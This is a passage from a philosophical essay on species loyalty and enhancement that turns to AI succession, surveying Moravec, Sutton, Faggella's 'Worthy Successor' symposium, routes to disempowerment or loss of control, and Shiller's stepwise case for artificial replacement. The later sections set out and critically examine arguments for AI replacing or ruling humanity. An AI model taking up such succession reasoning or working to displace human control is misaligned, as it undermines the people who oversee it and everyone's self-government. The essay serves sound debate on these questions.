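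### Harris's ape ancestors

In *Enhancing Evolution*, Harris defends his view with an argument from our evolutionary past, which Brömer (2014) summarises in *Enhancing Evolution, Transcending Human Nature*. Our ancestors changed enormously over hundreds of thousands of years, and if they had changed differently, we would be bonobos or chimpanzees. Harris thinks our ape ancestors would have had no good reason to prevent us from existing. He concludes that we have no good reason to prevent our successors from existing, or to judge them by the standard of today's bodies and minds.

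This argument works well against the view that all later creatures ought to keep the present human form. Apes who thought the same about their own form would have been wrong, and it would be odd if the principle had become true only when humans appeared.

But being glad that something happened doesn't show that people had no reason to prevent it. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees owes her existence to a war. She can be glad to be alive and still think that everyone at the time had excellent reasons to stop the war.

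An ape ancestor who foresaw the effects of our evolution and cared about all her descendants may also have had a reason to worry. Those descendants include chimpanzees and bonobos, which are both now endangered, largely because of us. Harris expects a new species to live alongside ours for a while, and during that time we could be in the chimpanzees' position. He can reply that this is a reason to prevent the mistreatment of individuals, which he would condemn anyway, and that it doesn't support preserving a species for its own sake.

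Harris also needs a standard for calling our successors "better". He mentions longer life, good health, resistance to disease and injury, and adaptation to a changing environment. Most of these are improvements from the point of view of creatures who dislike being ill and don't want to die. Adaptation alone is too weak a standard, because bacteria would also meet it.

### The charge of speciesism

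Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared it to racism. A racist gives a man's pain less weight because the man is black, though his race has no bearing on how much the pain matters. Singer thinks species is just as irrelevant, so if a pig and a human being would suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to discount the suffering of our altered descendants just because they were no longer human.

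Singer thinks that killing a person is usually worse than killing another animal, because persons are self-aware and can see themselves as existing over time. Philosophers call this sort of view personism. Personists judge each individual by their actual abilities, which leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that neither a human embryo nor a man in the last stages of dementia is a person.

### A human point of view

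The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He agrees that human beings have no special rank in the universe. Many Renaissance writers thought we did, and so in a way did Luther, who considered people wretchedly fallen but thought their fall was supremely important. Williams thinks Bertrand Russell made a similar mistake when he dwelt on how small and short-lived we are. Russell wrote as if we had failed a test of cosmic importance, but there is no such test, because the universe has no point of view. Human beings matter more than other creatures from our own point of view, and Williams says that people who put human beings first need not mean anything more than that.

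Critics ask what reason we have for preferring human beings. Williams thinks "it's a human being" is itself a reason. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental abilities. Racists, by contrast, have rarely treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans could similarly cite language or technology, but Williams doubts that such differences explain much of what we do. We use insecticides, for instance, although insects are astonishing creatures and only we have ranked our achievements above theirs.

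He then asks personists why self-awareness should matter if being human does not. They could answer that we value self-awareness, but we also value being human. If they say instead that a world containing self-aware beings is simply better, they have brought back the cosmic ranking.

Utilitarians such as Singer also answer that we should be guided by an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering impartially. Williams replies that anyone who did this would find it unbearable and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that such an observer would take on everyone's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that pleasure would be little consolation to someone who felt all the world's torments at once. That may be true, but an impartial judge doesn't have to feel the suffering she weighs, just as a health minister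 can give every patient's pain the same weight without being in pain herself.

Williams still thinks that concern for animals is part of being humane, and that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular policies.

### The benevolent aliens

Williams says the only question about animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue with us. He imagines aliens to see what changes when the other creatures can argue. Some are kind but revolting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live rather close to us. The more important ones are fairly good-looking, very reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

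Williams expects human beings to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, and he thinks everyone would understand this appeal, because we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. The collaborators would appeal to moral principles they share with the aliens. Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, decide that this part of the universe will never improve until we are removed. Collaborators who hesitate can't be sure that their hesitation isn't one more selfish prejudice. The only question left at that point, he says, is "Which side are you on?"

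In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer says he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks that if removing our species were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our instinct to defend it. This is admirably consistent, but other liberal critics don't have to agree, because they can resist for reasons unrelated to species. Killing people to improve the galaxy violates their rights, as does altering their minds without their consent, and an alien could make the same complaint if we tried to remove her.

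A better test of species loyalty would violate nobody's rights. Suppose the aliens threaten nobody, tell no lies, and offer couples a free treatment that lets them have alien children, who will be happier and kinder than human ones. Everyone accepts, and after a century or so the last human dies peacefully. Many people would probably still feel that something had gone wrong. That feeling gives Williams some support, although it could also come from a suspicion that nobody would accept such an offer without being tricked.

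### Savulescu's reply

In "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009), Savulescu calls Williams's essay the most sophisticated defence of a widely held view, but rejects it. He argues that racists could treat race as a reason in itself, without any theory about intelligence, while people who favour humans could invent bad theories, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have mostly worked in practice. But Savulescu seems right about what matters here, because a racist who gave up all his false beliefs about black people and still thought they counted for less would be hardly less objectionable.

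Savulescu also denies that personists need a cosmic ranking. He thinks we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we care about it. If reasons depended on what we cared about, he says, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to start. Grau considers this a caricature of Williams's view. For Williams, someone has a reason to do something if she could reach it by sound reasoning from her existing motives, which include loyalties and patterns of emotion as well as desires. Many neglectful parents could come to care about their children in this way. Grau adds that even if some reasons don't depend on our motives, humans might have such a reason to care about humanity. So this part of the dispute doesn't settle whether species membership matters.

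Savulescu objects mainly that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on facts such as chromosomal structure or who can breed with whom. He imagines us discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and doubts that this would bother us much. Grau replies that "human being" isn't a biologist's term in everyday moral thought, and that we would still regard the silicon people as human.

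This is a good defence of Williams, but it doesn't help preservationists much. If people with a completely different chemistry can be human in the sense that matters, so can a girl with an edited genome. Her much more heavily edited grandchildren probably can too, as long as they grow up among us and live recognisably human lives.

On the aliens, Savulescu says self-interest might justify someone in fighting for her life even if morality required her to give it up. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who reject species loyalty could have a moral case for resisting. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". That is close to Singer's answer, though Savulescu is more hesitant.

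### Species loyalty and racial loyalty

Williams has a better way to distinguish species loyalty from racism. Oppressed groups can speak for themselves, so a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With animals, that is the only possible question. The difference is important, but it disappears once the outsiders can talk. Altered human beings could argue with us from childhood, so anyone who discounted their interests because they belonged to a new species would be acting much like that white man.

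He also points out that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but oppose it in dominant ones, and he compares the humans who resist the aliens to Basque separatists. He doesn't try to explain this difference in attitude, but one plausible explanation is that weak groups use loyalty to protect themselves, while strong groups use it to keep others down. If so, whether species loyalty resembles racism depends partly on who has the power. Humans facing much stronger aliens would be in a position like the Basques'. But if billions of unaltered people shut a few thousand altered children out of their schools, they would be more like the white majority in a segregated town.

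In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, the liberal critics Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) try to construct a more defensible kind of loyalty. They start from the fact that a man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but may not save one stranger instead of two because the one is of his own race. These cases differ because the relationship between brothers is valuable in itself and shared race isn't. So anyone who favours humans has to show that belonging to the species is also a valuable relationship. They suggest that its value could come from history, since all humans, and only humans, share the history in which our distinctive abilities developed.

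They test this idea with two versions of the burning building case. In the first, a permanently unconscious human being is in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial person is in another, and they think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, both are persons but only one is human, and they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. Loyalty to humanity would then be a weak reason that matters only after we have met our duties to persons of every kind. They hold this conclusion tentatively and admit that such loyalty may turn out to be mere speciesism.

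An appeal to shared history gives a racist no reason to favour his own race, because all races share the history that gave us language and reasoning, which is much older than the history of any one race. Our altered descendants would also share it, because our history would be part of theirs. An appeal to history might therefore allow us to favour human beings over visitors from another planet, but it gives us hardly any reason to favour unaltered people over altered ones. Pugh and colleagues think it could give us some reason to preserve the traits our history has produced, but they consider that reason too weak to justify forbidding enhancements needed to protect people.

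### Kagan and Superman

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016) that speciesism isn't necessarily a mere prejudice, and that most people aren't speciesists anyway.

His criticism of Singer concerns the principle that we should give equal consideration to similar interests. François Jaquet (2022), in a paper also called *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents it as a dilemma. On one reading, the principle forbids ever giving similar interests different weights. This has counterexamples, since many people would give a murderer's comfort less weight than his victim's. On the other reading, it forbids only differences based on irrelevant features. But Singer and his opponents disagree about whether species is irrelevant, so he can't use the principle to prove that it is. This criticism seems fair. The analogy with racism may make someone doubt that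 species matters, but it doesn't show that species is irrelevant.

Kagan argues that few people are speciesists, using the example of Superman, who comes from the planet Krypton. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of a lecture Kagan gave, recounts his claim that no one thinks Superman matters less for being of another species, because we care that he is a person. The example is a little too easy, since Superman looks like a man, grew up in Kansas and loves a human woman, so he is nearly human in Grau's everyday sense. A harder case would be a Superman who looked like one of Williams's wormy-faced aliens. Most people would want to spend less time with him, but it isn't obvious that they would think his pain mattered less.

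Kagan has to explain why human beings who aren't persons should count for more than animals. He suggests a view called modal personism, on which a being also counts for more if it *could have been* a person. A man who suffered severe brain damage at birth could have been a person, but a cat could not. If someone's genes are essential to who he is, however, this view doesn't cover people whose genes never allowed the necessary brain to develop. McMahan raises a related objection in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015). Kagan also considers giving extra weight to anyone whose species typically has persons as its adult members. Singer observes in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural-law writers have long defended this view. These difficulties matter a great deal for disabled people and animals, but not for altered human beings who can reason and plan their lives, because they would be persons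 whatever their species.

### Values relative to a species

Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable relative to our species. Humans can be right to treasure them even if members of another species would see no value in them and would not be mistaken. People who enhanced themselves so much that they were no longer human might therefore lose much of what they now have reason to value, even if they enjoyed their new lives.

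A woman who loves singing in a choir might consider an enhancement that would make her hearing far more precise. Afterwards, even the best human choir would sound unpleasant to her, but she would enjoy music that no present human could follow. By the standards she would then have, the change would be an improvement. On Agar's argument, she can also judge it by the standards she has when she decides, and by those it may look like a bad exchange. This fits Groll and Lott's claim that radical enhancement can't be justified as good for *us*, and it doesn't depend on ranking human beings above other creatures.

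However, people sometimes have good reason to exchange one set of pleasures for another. Small children love building sandcastles and most adults don't, yet hardly anyone thinks growing up leaves people worse off. Agar could reasonably reply that growing up is part of a human life, but his argument still doesn't apply easily to people altered as embryos. A girl born with the new hearing would never have loved human choirs, so she would have nothing to give up. Her parents might be sad that they couldn't share their music with her, which would be a loss to the family.

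It is also doubtful that the species is the right unit. Many people are bored by choirs, and what someone treasures often depends on upbringing or temperament. If the values that matter are relative to individuals, the singer has as much reason to refuse a drug that would merely make her prefer football.

### Why humanity's future matters to the living

People now alive may care about humanity's future even if the species has no moral standing and they have no right to favour its members. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how we would react to learning that everyone had become infertile, so that humanity would die out with the people already living. Nobody would die any earlier, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose much of their interest in what they were doing. A scientist looking for a cancer cure that might take eighty years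 to find, for example, would have little reason to continue.

Liberal critics can accept all of this, because it concerns the effects of extinction on persons. But it justifies preserving only what people actually care about, which is often not the survival of *Homo sapiens*. The scientist wants patients to benefit from her work. A historian wants readers, and probably wouldn't mind if they had enhanced memories. Both want somebody to carry on what they have started, and altered descendants could do that.

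Some people want their successors to be biologically human, and liberal critics should count that wish along with everyone else's, though this leaves open how much weight it deserves. A grandfather may badly want his descendants to marry within his religion, and it would be unkind to tell him that this doesn't matter, but his wish doesn't give him a veto over whom they marry.

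## Applying the case for preservation to AI succession

A grandfather whose descendants marry outside his religion still has human descendants. An artificial mind would have no human parents or body, so it would comfort people who want human successors even less. Some people who build or study AI nevertheless think it should inherit the world, and they often describe it as our child.

### The people who favour succession

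The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1987 that machines would become as complex as we are and then go beyond anything we know. He thought we could take pride when they "refer to themselves as our descendants" (Wright 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*). The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines through reward, also compares AIs to our children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to such views, quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children without treating them as machines to control, and that "AI will be no different". The economist Robin Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and thinks that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

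The comparison with children gives these writers less support than they want, because parents don't normally expect their child to take over from everybody else's children. Hanson's appeal to evolution is doubtful even if evolution is a good guide to what we ought to want. Natural selection, as biologists usually understand it, favours organisms that pass on their genes, and an AI carries none of ours. Selection is also a poor guide to what we ought to want, since it gave us a taste for far too much sugar.

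Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, relies less on kinship. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience and moral value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he organised in New York in September 2025 on how to create a "Worthy Successor". People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

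The guests wanted different futures. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped to merge people with AI, though he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he could accept it if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in the machines because they had learned from human writing.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas might spread because people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and a story in which they are heroes relieves the tension. A reader objected in the comments that it is bad form to explain why opponents believe something before answering their arguments, and that one could explain away worries about AI safety in the same way. The objection is fair, since people can believe something because it comforts them and still be right.

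### Four routes

Artificial minds could replace humanity as the main bearers of civilisation in at least four ways:

- AI, or people using it, could kill everyone or remove them by force.
- People could choose to stop having children, and AI would carry on after the last of them died.
- People could merge with machines by small steps until little or nothing of the human body remained.
- Humans could survive while AI made the decisions that shaped the future.

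*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which some people want a "fresh start", with AI replacing humans and their flaws. Their plan would require murdering everyone else, so preservationists and liberal critics can condemn it equally, without relying on a theory of human nature.

If people stop having children, nobody has to violate anyone's rights, provided that the choice is really free, though it might not be. Suppose companies sold artificial companions designed to be more rewarding than a spouse or a baby. Each buyer would have chosen freely in the ordinary sense, but we would have good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole had decided to stop having children.

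Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that merger has more support in Silicon Valley than talk of replacement suggests. Many people there reject a future that belongs to separate machines and want instead to upload their minds and become posthuman extensions of themselves. Torres counts this as a wish for human extinction too. That seems right about the biological species, but someone who expects to survive the process hopes for something very different from someone who expects a machine to replace them. As with the biologist's select group, merger for some people could mean removal for the rest.

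The remaining route depends on what it means to be in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. On this definition, people can keep control at one level and lose it at another. A family might still choose its meals and its home even if no human had any influence over the law. People can also lose control without AI gaining it, for example if the food supply were badly disrupted.

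Not every loss of control to AI amounts to succession. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes domination, in which AI exercises power over people, from incapacitation, in which it undermines their power to get what they want. He adds disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to succession, and it could happen even if the machines treated everyone kindly.

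Some people who build AI expect humans to hand over control to it, or even favour this. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), for *Handing over humanity*, that he did not prefer permanent rule by a superintelligence, but saw no other option and feared extinction much more. Critics call support for such a handover "handoverism". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the blogger Connor Williams (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied supporting it, but argues that Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

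Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, thinks people assume too readily that a new form of life must drive out older ones. Bacteria did not disappear when more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. These examples are a good answer to the claim that extinction is inevitable. They are less reassuring about whether humans would keep control, since the most common bird in the world is now the chicken, which humans farm.

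### Robots and the self-understanding of the species

Habermas discusses artificial successors only briefly. He describes computer engineers who imagine autonomous robots that would make flesh-and-blood humans "a model doomed to extinction". He isn't sure whether to take this as feverish imagination or serious prediction, and he says genetic engineering does not yet go so far. But he uses the robots as an example of how technology might change our picture of ourselves until it is no longer compatible with running our own lives and being responsible for what we do.

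In his view, these visions upset two things that everyday life takes for granted. Bodies full of implants would mix the grown with the made, and intelligence stored on a hard drive would separate the productivity of the human mind from "live subjectivity", meaning somebody's experience of living a life. A machine might, for example, produce a moving apology without anyone being sorry. Genetic design doesn't cause this separation, because a girl with an edited memory still has to learn things and care about some of them.

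This gives species ethics a stronger case against AI than it had against gene editing. If most of the reasons people heard came from systems that didn't mean them, people might start to treat reasons as mere output and stop expecting anyone to vouch for them. This is still a prediction, and the danger doesn't depend on succession. Machines that wrote most letters and speeches could have this effect while humans stayed in charge.

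Species ethics applies most directly to cases where humans survive but are not in control. Habermas worries that a complex society could be run without relying on its citizens' morality, and government by AI would be one way to do that. Citizens with no public decisions to make would seldom have to justify themselves to strangers. They would still make promises to friends and quarrel with their families, so morality would probably continue in private life. Its confinement there would be a serious loss, and a more plausible one than Habermas's moral void.

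Species ethics gives no reason to object to successors who would reason with one another as equals, but Habermas would still object that somebody had designed them.

### The complaint of a designed mind

According to the argument about authorship, people can object to being designed by others. Humans displaced by AI cannot object on this ground, because nobody designed them. If the AI is a person, however, it can object to having been designed.

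Suppose a company makes an artificial person called Vera to run hospitals, and chooses her purposes and temperament. The girl whose parents wanted a scholar can at least become a carpenter, but if Vera wanted to become one, her makers might well regard this as a fault and correct it. Habermas lets designers presume consent only to prevent extreme evils, and making Vera does not rescue her from any evil. His principle therefore forbids the company to make her, even if she is the only one of her kind and never takes anybody's job.

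Real AI systems fit Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made imperfectly. Developers train them on huge amounts of text without specifying each trait, and the results often surprise the developers. Habermas might recognise something like growth in this. But developers still train the systems for their own purposes and can retrain them if they dislike the result.

Vera also raises the hardest question Dworkin put to Habermas, about a design that covers someone's whole identity. Parents can already choose a child's sex by testing embryos. Habermas thinks a boy can't plausibly tell his parents that he would rather they had made him a girl, because he has no earlier, sexless self from which to make the comparison. If he can't complain about something so basic, it seems odd that he could object to a choice about his memory.

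Habermas answers that designing a person's entire biological identity would still be open to criticism. He compares it to "the creation of a Golem", the clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. A person with one edited trait can imagine herself without it and object, but a fully designed person can't imagine an undesigned version of herself, so other people have to object for her. He argues that choosing a child's sex seems harmless only because there is no moral reason to prefer one sex to the other.

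Vera is more of a Golem than any edited child could be, since her makers would control her education as well as her original makeup. This makes Habermas's reply awkward, because he locates the injury in a conflict between the designed person's plans and the designer's intentions, and Vera's makers could ensure that her only plans were theirs. She would feel no conflict, just as Sandel's altered hens would feel no wish to roam. Most people would probably find her contentment more disturbing than a rebellion. If so, they object to making a servile person, not only to Vera's inability to see herself as an author. Gheaus's complaint about unequal choice applies more easily, even if Vera could not otherwise have existed, because the company chose everything about her and gave her no choice about the company.

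Developers try to give AI systems values friendly to humans partly so that the systems won't displace anyone. If those systems are persons, the authorship argument counts against doing so. Preservationists would then be in uncomfortable agreement with the advocates of succession, who, as Vox describes them, also think it wrong to align AI with human values, though they want the machines to take over. A preservationist can avoid this agreement by holding that nobody should make artificial persons. That would prevent artificial persons from succeeding us, but it wouldn't stop machines with no inner life, which Habermas's argument doesn't protect and which might displace us just as thoroughly.

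His argument against permanent dependence does support protecting displaced humans, because people under a superintelligence would never outgrow their dependence on it, and neither would their grandchildren. The machine would also have continuing power over them, which parents do not acquire merely by editing an embryo. The symmetry argument is therefore much stronger against government by AI than against genetic enhancement, and it is equally strong against humans keeping artificial persons as permanent servants.

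Human beings would have built a superintelligence, so citizens who depended on it would also depend on whoever had chosen its aims. This weakens the possible reply that Habermas could allow such dependence because a superintelligence, like God, would not be a fellow member of the community.

### Whether Factor X would admit a machine

A machine that reasoned and talked but felt nothing would lack Fukuyama's Factor X, and so would have no claim to equal respect. If it also had emotions and could make moral choices, whether it qualified would depend on how closely it had to resemble us. Fukuyama could exclude it because its capacities were not combined in the human way, but he would then have to exclude heavily edited people such as Ines too. If having the capacities is enough, Vera might qualify as fully as a human does.

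Neither answer does much to preserve humanity. Denying a machine equal rights settles what we owe it but doesn't limit what it can do to us. Building AI doesn't change human nature either. Unless people merged with machines, they would continue to share Factor X for as long as any of them survived. Fukuyama's claim about the basis of rights therefore applies to merger but largely not to the other routes to succession.

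Fukuyama's political prediction fits AI succession much better. Faggella hopes for a successor that is "above man as man is above rodents", which is close to the rank Fukuyama feared some altered people would claim. The owners of the machines might claim a similar rank first. Families who bought enhancements would have to wait for their children to grow up, and the children would still need other people to work for them and fight their wars. Owners of machines that could do all of this would need hardly anyone. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar danger, in which people lose the leverage they now have through their labour and their place in institutions. The case for equal rights would be as strong as ever, but the rights would be much harder to enforce.

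### Mastery and its surrender

Sandel criticises the drive to mastery, and the advocates of succession seem to combine it with its opposite. Building a mind to order is about as ambitious as that drive can get, but handing the world over to that mind means giving mastery up. Sutton's advice to let AI systems "grow into their own beings" resembles the openness to the unbidden that Sandel wants from parents. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, describes the movement as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. That sounds humble, but Kahane's doubt about humility towards a process without a purpose applies here too.

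Sandel has a good reason to reject the resemblance. Parents who are open to the unbidden welcome a child who hasn't passed any test. Faggella wants a *worthy* successor, and would have humans give way because something else scored higher. Someone can surrender control in this way without appreciating what he was given. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. Whatever he meant, his description shows very little sense of human life as a gift.

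Some of Sandel's predictions about society would be reversed if AI took control from people. He fears that more choice brings more blame, but people who controlled very little could not be blamed for much. They might also be less conceited about their talents if no human talent could earn a living. Solidarity could grow because people would have less to boast about, or weaken because they would need one another less.

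A more important limitation is that Sandel's argument applies only where somebody wants to master something. Chin and colleagues cite work by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could gradually drift away from what people want. For example, one firm might replace some of its staff with AI, forcing its rivals to follow, and governments might come to depend on taxes from the machines. The managers may all be modest people who fear bankruptcy, so a change of attitude might not help.

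### Cherishing what AI would replace

Cohen's conservatism needs less adjustment than any of these arguments, because the loss is obvious if machines replace humanity, whereas it was hard to say what a genetic edit destroys. Faggella's image of a torch that should give way to any better carrier also expresses the view of value that Cohen rejects. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns that the utilitarian aim of maximising total wellbeing could lead to the same recommendation. Cohen would not be satisfied that humanity survives in the text on which machines were trained, just as keeping photographs of the *David* would not make up for destroying it.

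He can condemn some routes to succession more easily than others. If people merely stop having children, nobody dies early, so to condemn this route he has to say that humanity is valuable over and above its present members. This is plausible, since people mourn the death of a language even when all its speakers died of old age and their grandchildren speak another one well. The loss of humanity would be a reason to have children, though hardly a reason to make anyone have them.

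Merging with AI brings back the problem of organic change. Artificial ears might be a compatible addition to human nature, like plumbing in an old college, and a complete upload might be out of keeping with it, like a glass tower in the college's quad. But a long enough series of small improvements might end in a complete upload. If humans survive but lose control to AI, Cohen could point out that the paintings, colleges and friendships would still exist. Self-government would be gone, however, and many people cherish it as much as any building.

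Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh what we lose. Someone who believes that AI could fill galaxies with bliss will think no gain could be larger. Cohen can reply that existing things would have no protection if an optimistic forecast were enough to override it. But his principle doesn't forbid adding artificial minds to a world that also keeps us. Since it protects valuable things because they exist, it would also protect valuable artificial minds once they existed.

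*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a more cautious argument that does not need Cohen's principle. We understand consciousness and value poorly, so replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy something whose importance we hadn't noticed. The essay adds that biological humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that any decision to hand over the world should wait until they have. This is a strong case for delay, but it raises a difficulty for preservationists, because one way to make biological humans wiser might be to enhance them.

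### Williams's question about sides

According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Bernard Williams would have told Musk not to be embarrassed by the charge. If "it's a human being" is a reason to help someone, it can also be a reason to keep the world habitable for human beings. Williams asked which side we would be on if aliens came to Earth, and the prospect of AI succession now raises the same question.

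Williams's argument is stronger when applied to AI than to his own example of aliens. The aliens already exist and have interests of their own, so resisting them might harm someone. Nobody has to build an artificial ruler, and if nobody does, there is no ruler to harm. Humans can therefore act on their loyalty to humanity much earlier and with much less risk of doing wrong.

It is less clear that the loyalty excludes AI. Moravec's machine descendants are supposed to be our children, much as Grau's silicon people could be human. But the silicon people had always lived among us as neighbours and relations, and no present AI system has. The shared history on which Pugh and colleagues base loyalty to humanity gives a less definite answer, because AI systems learn from the written record of it. A library also holds that record, however, so learning from it may not be enough to share in the history.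 A robot brought up in a human family for twenty years would be harder to exclude, and it isn't obvious that Williams would want to exclude it.

Loyalty to one's own side is easier to defend when that side is weaker, as humans would be against more powerful machines. If a few artificial persons depended entirely on us, an appeal to loyalty could easily become an excuse for owning them. If duties to persons of every kind come first, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, a country short of electricity could justifiably heat its homes before creating more artificial persons, but not switch off existing ones to power Christmas lights.

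### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Catholic Church has rejected succession. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal letter on Church teaching, that deals largely with AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* criticises transhumanism and posthumanism, and honours people who "have helped to make history more human", among them Marie Curie, Mother Teresa and Benazir Bhutto. It also honours martyrs, including parents, nurses and others it calls martyrs of everyday life. Fernandez (2026), the cardinal who presented the text, quotes its conclusion that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed".

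Part of the case is religious. The encyclical bases solidarity on the belief that God created every human being in his own image, and it describes the grandeur of humanity as "given to us as a gift". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to protect human beings that no machine's achievements could outweigh. A person without that belief can still agree with Sandel that we did not earn our talents, but cannot appeal to a giver whose intentions would forbid replacing us.

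The examples of good people don't depend on such a belief. According to the National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Leo chose to begin with a natural humanism because people who have lost their sense of human grandeur could not understand why God would become human. Read this way, the passage about nurses and parents is close to Cohen's view, because Leo asks readers to look at particular human lives and see why they are worth cherishing, even with their wounds.

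On this secular reading, however, the conclusion is too strong. Cherishing humanity gives people a reason to refuse a replacement and to regret one if it came. But it doesn't show that replacement could never be justified, and it gives them no reason to object to being surpassed. Mother Teresa would be no less admirable if someone else turned out to be kinder. The absolute ban on replacement and the objection to being surpassed both seem to need the religious premises.

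Vox objects that this kind of humanism values only humans as they are now, although our species has always been changing, as when farming reshaped our jaws. That is a reasonable objection to a ban on all enhancement, and perhaps to a ban on gradual merger. It gives little support to the rest of the case for succession, because the fact that humans have changed doesn't mean they have agreed to be replaced.

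### Who would have to agree

*Magnifica Humanitas* also includes a principle that almost anyone could accept, which the Church calls subsidiarity. Decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, and nobody should present those people with a choice that others have already made. The encyclical applies this to data and digital platforms, where it says a handful of actors must not dictate decisions on their own. A choice about whether AI should succeed humanity would affect everyone, and so far advocates of succession have discussed it at a private symposium.

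Surveys suggest that most Americans would refuse succession by AI. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent US adults, about futures that AI companies regard as successes. Teslo reports that 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control.

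These questions concern rule by AI in a world where humans survive, so they don't measure what people think of being replaced by AI. People who refuse to be governed by machines probably wouldn't want to die out in their favour either, but a survey would have to test this. The Blue Rose figures also suggest that people distinguish between AI existing and AI ruling, since only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

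A poll can show that people haven't consented to succession, though not that succession is wrong. The lack of consent matters most for the routes that are supposed to be peaceful. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. Opinion could change, but if most voters in 2060 wanted AI to govern them, they could agree to it only for themselves. Their grandchildren would be born under rulers they might never be able to vote out. In that respect they would be worse off than Habermas's edited girl, who at eighteen can at least help to repeal the law.

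## What liberal premises imply about AI succession

Liberal critics can't object to AI succession on behalf of the human species, because they deny that the species has any moral standing. They may even seem committed to accepting it. If parents ought to choose the child who will have the best life, and the child's species doesn't matter, perhaps they ought to choose an artificial child once its life would be better than a human child's. If all parents ought to do this, human beings ought to die out. Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* reaches roughly this conclusion.

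### Shiller's argument

Laid out in steps, his reasoning is this:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out our own failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
3. If we can make future lives much better without giving up very much ourselves, we ought to, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
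4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and effort that sustain human beings would produce more wellbeing if we spent them on artificial ones.
5. Humanity could die out at little cost to anyone alive, because people would simply have fewer human children, or none.
6. So once such minds are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but he doesn't say that we would be doing wrong if we stayed. He rules out force and suicide, and he grants that people may have a right to have human children.

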